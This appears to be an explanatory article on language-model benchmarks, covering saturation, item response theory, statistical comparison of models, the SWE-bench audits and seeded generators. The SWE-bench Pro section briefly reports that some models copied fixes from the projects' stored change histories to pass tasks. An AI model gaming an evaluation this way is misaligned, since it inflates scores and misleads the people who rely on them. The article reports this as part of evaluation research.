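# Fixed and parametric benchmarks for language models: saturation, diagnostic value and automated generation

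## What fixed and parametric benchmarks are

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the test is usually a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, and the result is a percentage. Most benchmarks are fixed, which means their makers write or collect the questions once and use the same set to test every model. A parametric benchmark is a program that generates questions on demand. The user chooses a random seed, which determines the particular questions, and one or more settings that should make them harder or easier.

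Benchmarking is older than language models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same test program on several computers before deciding which to purchase. In the mid-1980s, speech recognition and machine translation researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted a similar arrangement, with shared data, one narrow task and a referee who scored every entry the same way. Language model benchmarks descend from this arrangement, though their makers often aim at something much broader than one task.

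### Parts of a benchmark, uses of a score

Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability and that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. We can divide this further into the questions, the answer key, the scoring rule and the reported number. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). One of its questions is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer key lists the correct options, here B. Under the scoring rule, the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability, and this is marked right or wrong. The reported number is the share of right answers over 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for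 blind guessing.

The scoring rule can change the reported score considerably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current models 544 elementary prompts arranged in groups of four close variants. On single tries, the top five models scored 96% to 98%. When a group counted only if the model got every variant right on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%. The single-try score is the relevant one for a casual user, but the stricter score matters more to a company that wants to run the model unattended.

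People use benchmark scores to rank models, track progress over time, and find out what a model is bad at. A benchmark can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. *Benchmark^2* (2026) notes that research plans and decisions about which model to deploy depend on these scores.

GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018 with a single overall score, is the clearest early case. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans, so the score could no longer measure progress towards human performance. But GLUE also had a separate diagnostic set, which experts had built to probe particular features of language such as negation and disjunction, and it revealed weaknesses that the overall score did not. The systems reached 0.42 on a correlation scale where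 humans reached 0.80, and on some features they did no better than chance.

The same thing happens with current models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, published results on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. The two models tied at 78% on reasoning, so the whole gap came from knowledge, where they scored 58% and 50%. The ranking is correct for the exam as a whole, but it does not show that Claude Opus 5.5 reasons better. Rankings also differ between tests, with six different models holding the top places on the nine tests in the company's index.

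A more basic worry is whether a benchmark's score measures the ability it is named for. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, and they argue that a finite dataset is no better able to represent "general" language understanding. The objection also applies to generated benchmarks, because a program that writes a million sums still tests only the ability to do sums.

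### Two definitions and a small example

A fixed benchmark is a finite set of question and answer pairs,

*D* = {(*q*₁, *a*₁), (*q*₂, *a*₂), ..., (*q*ₙ, *a*ₙ)},

which does not change after release. Fixed does not have to mean public. GLUE's makers kept its test data private, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or held-back answers.

A parametric benchmark replaces the set with a generator *G*, a program that takes a seed *s* and a difficulty parameter *d* and returns one question with its answer. Each such question is an instance. If the evaluator picks a set of seeds *S*, the test is

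{*G*(*s*, *d*) : *s* in *S*},

and it has as many questions as there are seeds in *S*. This is close to the notation of Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A²utoLPBench*, whose generator writes linear programming problems (find the largest value of some quantity, such as profit, within a list of limits). Their difficulty setting is a pair of numbers, the count of variables and the count of limits. The seed is only the number that starts the program's random choices. The same seed, settings and version of the code give the same question, so two laboratories can test on identical questions without sending each other a file.

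A small example comes from Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of how models fail at algebra. The question is a sum of *K* products of single digits. To write one, a program draws 2*K* digits at random, joins them up and works out the total. At *K* = 2 an instance is

3 × 2 + 6 × 5,

and the answer is 36. At *K* = 30 an instance begins

6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4 + ...

and goes on for another twenty-seven products. No single step has become harder. There are just many more results to keep hold of before the final addition. There is also far more room for new questions: if the digits run from 1 to 9, there are 6,561 possible expressions at *K* = 2 and about 10⁵⁷ at *K* = 30.

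The generator supplies the questions and the answer key, but someone still has to choose a scoring rule. Patil and colleagues accept any answer within 0.5% of the true value. For thirty products of evenly spread digits, the total is typically around 750, so an answer that is off by three would count as correct.

A parametric benchmark can easily become a fixed one. Ren and colleagues also publish a file of 256 ready-made instances, from seeds 300,001 to 300,256, so that different papers can compare results. That file is a fixed benchmark, and they acknowledge that it can end up in training data like any other. The generator helps avoid this problem only if evaluators draw new seeds.

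### Templates, generators and model-written questions

Researchers often call any benchmark whose questions change "dynamic". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey these benchmarks in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. The methods they cover have little in common beyond the aim of keeping test questions out of training data.

The simplest kind is a template, a question with blanks in it, such as "A shop sells ___ boxes of ___ pencils. How many pencils is that?" A program fills the blanks with random numbers and computes the answer. The numbers change, but the solution steps stay the same. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, works like this. In the notation above, a template is *G*(*s*), with a seed and no difficulty parameter.

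A generator with a difficulty parameter can also change the structure of the problem. DyVal builds a random network of quantities in which some depend on others, turns it into English sentences by fixed rules, and generates a question about the last value in the chain of dependencies. Adding quantities and links should make the question harder. NPHardEval similarly varies the size of random maps in the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places.

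Another approach is to have a language model write the questions. Auto-Dataset, for instance, prompts a model to rewrite questions from existing benchmarks, either in the style of the original or at another level of difficulty. This approach can cover subjects for which nobody knows how to write a generator, such as history or law, but it doesn't guarantee that the question makes sense or that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues mention that when human annotators checked LatestEval, a partly model-written test, they found that in about 10% of the samples either the text did not support the answer or the question had no answer.

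Some benchmarks mix fixed and parametric elements, which can make them hard to classify. Ren and colleagues use a program to set the problem and its answer, then have a language model write a story about factories or diets around the numbers. Benchmarks such as LiveBench are better thought of as a series of fixed benchmarks, since people have to collect new questions every few months from recent competitions and other fresh sources.

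### How fixed sets replaced one another

The scores in this part are historical, and current models far exceed most of them. When GLUE appeared in 2018, the strongest baseline without pretraining (a first round of training on large amounts of ordinary text) scored 63.7. The first GPT model then reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, and about a year after GLUE's release the best system had passed the estimate of human performance. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE to replace it. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six from about thirty proposals, after discarding those that left too little room for improvement. About a year later, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, performance on SuperGLUE was also essentially at human level.

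Their own benchmark, MMLU, tested school and professional knowledge instead of language skills. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the American medical licensing exam. The team estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess, and expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It did endure for a while. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later the leading models still scored between 86% and 87%.

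That bunching prompted Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) to make a harder version of MMLU, called *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that at least five of eight small models had answered correctly, added new problems that require more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

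*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) came next, when models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU. It has 2,500 expert questions, and its stated aim was to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original version under "Legacy Evaluations", next to MMLU-Pro. The company's index uses HLE-Diamond instead, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. The top score on it is 68%, so models still have room to improve.

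*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* gives two causes for this cycle: models are improving, and many of the test sets have probably ended up in their training data. It is hard to tell from a high score alone which cause produced it.

### Generated tests and the case for them

Generated tests predate MMLU and large language models. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) at Facebook released bAbI, a set of twenty small tasks generated from a simulated world like an old text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The program describes these events in simple English and attaches a question, as in "John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football?" The simulation keeps track of where everything is, so the program can look up the answer and no human has to write an answer key.

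Weston and colleagues designed bAbI for diagnosis, because existing reading tests mixed so many skills that a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of them. They modelled their tasks on software testing, where each small test checks one thing. The first three tasks form a rough difficulty scale, needing one, two and three facts from the story. The researchers also published the generator code, hoping that others would add tasks that new models would fail. The drawback was a very small world, with a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically four characters, six places and three objects. Unlike today's benchmarks, bAbI also supplied training questions from the same simulation, so a system could practise on exactly the kind of question it would meet in the test.

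Ten years later, people argue for generators mostly because they could help tests keep up with the models. Generators are supposed to produce questions no model has seen when given a new seed, and to keep the test hard when the difficulty parameter is raised. Patil and colleagues point out that raising the difficulty in their system means changing one integer. Because a program works out the answers, nobody has to pay annotators to write or check them. Ren and colleagues list "properties no fixed dataset can match", though they add that these follow from the design and not from any measurement of difficulty.

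The argument for parametric benchmarks is that they supply new problems, adjustable difficulty and correct answers. Each of these claims needs evidence before anyone relies on it. A sum with new digits may hardly count as new for a model trained on a million such sums. Longer problems could be harder only because there is more text to read. The answer key can be correct for the problem inside the program but wrong for the problem as worded, if an error occurred when the program turned it into text.

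## How a fixed benchmark stops separating the best models

A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help compare models because it adds the same amount to every score. When a fixed benchmark comes out, many of its questions fall between these extremes. As models improve, the best ones all answer more and more of these questions correctly, until only a fraction of the benchmark still affects the ranking at the top. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the preceding six months all answered it correctly, and as unsaturated otherwise.

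### What one answer reveals

Exam designers have a simple formula for this, the Rasch model. It puts test-takers and questions on the same scale, so that each language model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (*b*) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units above. Researchers can't observe θ or *b* directly, so they record which models answered which questions correctly and look for the values that best fit those results.

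Fisher information measures how much we learn about a model's ability from one answer. It equals the square of the curve's slope (how fast the chance of success, *P*, changes with ability) divided by the variance of the answer (how much it varies by chance). In the Rasch model, the slope and the variance both equal *P*(1 − *P*), so the information does too. It is 0.25 when the language model has a 50% chance of success, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. One answer at 50% gives about as much information as five answers at 95% or 25 at 99%.

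Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For 500 questions of equal difficulty, that error is 0.09 units at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. The standard error of the score itself falls, from 2.2 percentage points at 50% to 0.4 at 99%, which makes the loss of precision in ability easy to miss. Near the top, the gaps between models' scores shrink faster than the error in those scores. In each row of the following table, a second model is half a unit more able than the first.

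| First model's score | Information per question | Second model's score | Gap | Gap in standard errors (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 3.9 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.4% | 0.4 points | 0.7 |

By convention, a score gap is treated as real only if it is at least about two standard errors wide. The difference in ability is the same in all three rows, but the score gap is large enough to meet this threshold only in the first.

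A test can't distinguish between test takers who all get perfect scores. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that gradually became too easy. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth of test takers fell from 369 to 43. Changing the measurement scale didn't help, because no formula can separate people whose answers are all correct and therefore identical.

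A common extension of the Rasch model gives each question a second number *a*, its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The information then becomes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains. A question with high discrimination can give as much information as several with low discrimination, but it is still most useful when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) started from a suite of 5,255 test questions and found that many of them gave little information about any given model. It tests adaptive testing as one remedy, in which a program updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question next. But the program can only pick from existing questions, and a fixed set may have none hard enough for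 the strongest models.

### Where the questions lie

This problem seems to be common. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a version of the Rasch formula with four numbers per question to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU. Even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Under the plain Rasch formula, a model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 is now an old model, so these questions must be even easier for current models.

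The team then checked whether a smaller set of questions could rank the models better. They compared each ranking with one based on human votes in two public arenas. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. With the weak models left out, all 41,871 questions together gave a τ of only 0.24, and so did 1,000 questions picked at random. The 1,000 questions with the most Fisher information gave 0.90. The 1,000 with the highest discrimination gave 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them were practically identical. Those questions separated weak models from strong ones very well, but that doesn't help when only strong models are being ranked.

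The rise from 0.24 to 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which case the number of correctly ordered pairs would have risen from 13 to 20. The researchers also chose the questions using answers from the same models they then ranked. Still, the result shows that a large number of questions does not guarantee a correct ranking.

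A benchmark can also have hard questions but too few to separate the best models clearly. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. Two models both get 98% of the easy questions right, but the first gets 60% of the hard ones and the second gets 80%. Their overall scores are 94.2% and 96.2%, a gap of two points. If half the questions had been hard, the scores would have been 79% and 89%, a gap of ten points. Sun, Yu and colleagues built a general theory on this observation in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026). They treat the score as an average over difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level, and ask whether those weights match what the user cares about.

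They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, and rescaled the estimates to run from 0 to 1 within each benchmark. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes up to 32 times per question. They then calculated how far, on average, the questions would have to move along the scale to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, this distance was at least 0.1. For MATH-500, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems, it was 0.164. An even spread is only their default for users who don't know at what difficulty two models might differ. A company that wants a model for easy customer queries could reasonably prefer a test full of easy questions.

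Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, which are stretches of the scale with no questions. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap that covered at least a tenth of the scale. AIME24 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition that developers often use to track a model's progress during training. It had a gap of 0.18, and its five largest gaps together covered half the scale. Small sets inevitably have gaps, but HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, also had a gap of 0.165.

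In theory, the size of these gaps limits which improvements a benchmark can detect. Suppose training improves a model only on questions within a narrow band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap in difficulty, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, however many times the evaluator reruns the benchmark. If the band is wider than that gap, enough reruns will reveal the improvement.

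The theorem allows an improvement to fall entirely inside a gap between question difficulties, where the benchmark would miss it. In the Rasch model, however, which the paper uses to measure difficulty, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every question. A language model that followed the formula exactly could not improve at difficulty 0.5 without also improving a little at 0.4 and 0.6. Real training probably lies somewhere between these two cases, and the paper's figures describe the gaps without showing how many improvements the benchmarks have missed. Because each benchmark's difficulties are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a benchmark can also cover its scale evenly and still contain no questions that are hard for the best models.

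### An index of saturation

Estimating question difficulties requires results for every question, but public leaderboards often give only total scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of saturation that requires only the total scores and the number of questions. It defines a benchmark as saturated when statistics cannot reliably tell the top models apart and those models are close to the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If the top models are bunched together well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

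The index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. Its first ingredient is the standard error of the difference between them,

SE = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ ).

This is the textbook formula except for *n*ₑ, the effective number of questions. The textbook uses the actual number *n*, while Akhtar and colleagues use *n*^0.5, the square root. They then calculate

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE and index = exp(−*R*²).

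If the top five models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the scores spread out relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. The paper calls saturation "low" from 0.01 up to 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

On a benchmark with 500 questions, the best model might score 81% and the fifth best 76%. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.1539 + 0.1824) / 22.4) = 0.123. The gap of 0.05 is then *R* = 0.41 standard errors, and the index is exp(−*R*²) = 0.85, which counts as high saturation. If the formula uses all 500 questions instead, the standard error drops to 0.026, *R* rises to 1.93 and the index falls to 0.02, which counts as low. But an ordinary 95% test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, so it would narrowly fail to separate the two models even though the index is low.

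The default version errs in the opposite direction. The paper examines five benchmarks in detail. The last column below gives the same gaps in ordinary standard errors, using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index (default) | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 |
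| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench has high saturation by the index, but a standard significance test would easily separate its first and fifth models. The discrepancy between the index and the test grows with the size of the benchmark. With 10,000 questions, two models could be almost six ordinary standard errors apart and the index would still be 0.7.

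Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. Another argument for a larger error is that the textbook formula covers only the variation due to which questions are in the test, while leaderboards also differ in their prompts and settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting for that would multiply them by 1.7 to 2.5. The square root multiplies them by 4.7 for 500 questions and by 10 for 10,000, which is hard to justify on these grounds.

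The paper's own sensitivity check supports this. When the team replaced the square root with the full number of questions, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label, although the team notes that most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

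### Comparing models question by question

Both versions of the calculation treat the two scores as if the models had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same ones hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends taking advantage of this. If *A* and *B* are the two models' results on a question, the variance of the difference is

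Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the last term, the covariance, is large when the models succeed and fail together. The unpaired test leaves it out.

In the example with 81% and 76%, the models got 405 and 380 questions right. Suppose the better model solved 40 questions that the other missed, and missed 15 that the other solved. Both had the same result on the remaining 445, so those cancel out. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.6 points to 1.5. The five-point gap is now 3.4 standard errors wide, which makes it a clear win instead of a statistical tie, although the scores haven't changed. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the models would have disagreed on about 169 questions instead of 55, and pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

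Comparing every pair among five language models takes ten tests, and with that many there is a fair chance of finding a "significant" difference by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by fitting one statistical model to the results of all the language models at once. This approach can also account for related questions, such as several about the same text.

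Pairing makes better use of the information in a benchmark but can't add to it. On MATH-500, the first and fifth models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored 99.2% and 98.2%, or 496 and 491 right answers if each had one try per question. In the best possible case for telling them apart, the better model solved everything the other solved, plus five more. If the models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model about 6.25% of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way. Even this case would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

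### Which of sixty benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks, most taken from the reports that large developers published with their models between 2022 and late 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14 of those. The figure of nearly half is only a rough indication, because the labels depend heavily on the exponent.

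The index for these 29 benchmarks measures only whether the top scores are close together. The team had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score so far instead. A benchmark on which models are stuck can therefore get the same index as one they have solved. LiveBench reached 0.99 with top scores around 79%, despite its regular supply of new questions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorted benchmarks by type of task and found both cases. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, but most of the writing benchmarks had a high index with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that good writing is partly a matter of taste, so no model can ever match the expected answer every time, which would make some of the apparent stagnation permanent.

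A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks having higher values. Part of the effect of size is built into the formula. In the example above, scores of 81% and 76% gave an index of 0.85 with 500 questions, but would give 0.48 with 10,000. Larger benchmarks would therefore come out as less saturated even if their top scores were just as close together. More questions do reduce the error, but we can't tell from the study whether top scores on larger benchmarks also bunch together less for some other reason.

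Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age was more consistently associated with saturation in a regression that controlled for the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to a test that stays the same, though they acknowledge that their data don't show the cause. A simpler explanation is that more generations of improving models have been tested on older benchmarks.

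Several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful had no reliable effect. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and the 31 with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. Templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the rest either (*p* = 0.10). The comparison by answer format is fairly convincing, since the two groups are similar in size and age. The comparison by privacy is not, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large benefit could easily go unnoticed. The paper's conclusion that public benchmarks do not saturate faster is therefore too strong.

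The result on templates is also weak evidence about parametric benchmarks, mainly because the comparison did not test what happens when evaluators draw new questions for each model or make them harder over time. "Templated" here means that the questions follow a pattern, such as "What is the capital of ...?", and a file of such questions is still a fixed benchmark. The study compared only 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Fully synthetic benchmarks, which people did not write by hand, had low saturation in the study, but they were also recent.

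Age confounds several other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger (33 months on average, against 49). Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated and older (52 months against 31), and people may have found more faults in them because they had more time to look. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to build a fixed benchmark that lasts. But benchmarks whose questions were written in different ways also differed in age, and the team says only that expert writing "may improve robustness".

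Saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark tests a task fairly and the best models all score close to 100%, the most likely reason is that they can do the task. Someone who wants to know whether a model can handle school arithmetic then has an answer, even if the benchmark is useless for ranking. How far to trust that answer still depends on the scoring rule, as Kelly and colleagues showed with their elementary prompts.

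### What the last few points can measure

We have so far assumed that the answer key is correct and that the models were not trained on it. Small errors in a benchmark matter little when the best models score 40%. As scores rise to 80% or 95%, flawed questions make up a growing share of those still unsolved, and a model can gain the last few points by matching errors in the key or memorizing answers, without being more capable.

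SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or request in an open-source software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. Most of these tests come from the programmers who made the original fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier set and filter out the faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

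OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems the tests were too narrow, requiring details that the description never mentioned. In one of them, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so even a working solution fails if it gives the function a different name. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

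The audit covered only problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of those could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would leave room for an improvement of less than three points over the best result at the time, rather than 19.

Models could still pass some of the faulty problems if they had memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the improvement over the previous six months, although OpenAI does not say that the improvement came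 from them.

To see how widespread memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. All three had memorised parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a snippet of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a fix, including the line numbers. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which is unsurprising because the code is public. The test didn't measure how many points each model gained from memorisation, so nobody can correct the scores for it.

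OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, publishing the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a lower estimate from someone who had independently checked the whole set and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

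A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Weak tests raise scores, while overly strict ones lower them, and the final percentage mixes the two effects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories of changes, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for this reason.

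Much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% must still be real progress. Even if the best model had passed all 249 broken tasks, it would have needed to solve 338 sound ones, or 70% of them, while the model that scored 23.3% solved only 170 tasks in total. But the score can no longer show whether a model at 80% is better than one at 77%, since the 22 tasks between them could easily all be broken.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Other developers therefore cannot remove the bad tasks and rescore their models on the sound ones. Where part of a benchmark is known to be cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra wants leaderboards to also report a score for that part alone, along with the results of any audit and the checks for leaked answers.

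## Seeds: new questions of the same kind

The SWE-bench audits showed that memorised answers can raise a model's score on a fixed benchmark. Changing the seed of a parametric benchmark works well against a model that has memorised particular questions, but it offers little protection if the model was trained on output from the same generator.

### What a seed does

The same seed gives the same question because the generator computes its random-looking numbers by applying a fixed rule repeatedly, starting from the seed. A toy rule might be to multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from seed 7, this gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. To get digits from 2 to 9, the generator can divide each number by 8 and add 2 to the remainder, which turns the sequence into 8, 3, 2 and 5. The question is then 8 × 3 + 2 × 5, and the answer is 34. Seed 4 gives 9 × 8 +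 3 × 2. Real generators work on the same principle with far larger numbers.

The code has to stay the same too. If someone later adds a step that picks a character's name before the digits, that step uses up the first random number, and seed 7 now gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4. So anyone who wants a run to be repeatable has to publish the code version, the seeds, the settings, the prompt, the exact model version, and the grader. The grader may be a scoring program or an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers.

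*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. Each instance depends on a task, one of fifteen levels, two rules for ranking conflicting arguments, and a seed. The team used a fixed version of the program that computes the answers and checked it against an independent program. In the runs they checked, rescoring with the second program changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in bundles of invented documents. Eisner publishes a digital fingerprint of every source file so that others can confirm they are running the same code.

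These details are enough to recreate the questions, but the score may still change because many models respond differently to the same prompt each time, and providers don't always let users switch this off. It therefore helps to publish the individual results as well, as Eisner did with 17,400 scored records.

### Fresh seeds and fair comparisons

An evaluator has to decide how often to draw new seeds. Giving every model the same seeds for years makes scores easy to compare, but the test becomes a fixed benchmark whose questions can leak. Nobody can prepare for the questions if each model gets its own seeds, but one model may get an easier set than another.

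Separate seeds also rule out comparing models question by question. In the earlier example with scores of 81% and 76%, an evaluator who gave the two models different questions would have needed about three times as many questions for the same precision.

The simplest solution is to draw fresh seeds and run all the models on them together. No developer has seen the questions, and the comparison is fair. But old scores don't carry over, so the evaluator has to pay to rerun older models, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

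If the generator is public, the seeds also have to be hard to predict, so the evaluator should choose them at random after the models have finished training. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, use predictable seeds, each derived from the name of the month, such as "Dec-2023", and the text of an original question. They keep the generator private and release only finished sets of questions, so nobody else can use the seeds to produce next month's questions early.

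### Three kinds of leak

People usually think of contamination as a model having seen the exact test question during training. Developers try to prevent this by deleting training text that shares long strings of words with known tests. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such checks miss paraphrases and training text written by another model that was already contaminated.

In a template leak, the training data contain the same question with different numbers. The model can then learn the solution steps and only has to put in the new values. In a generator leak, the model has trained on so much of the program's output that it has learned the whole distribution: which kinds of problem occur, how the program words them, and which shortcuts work.

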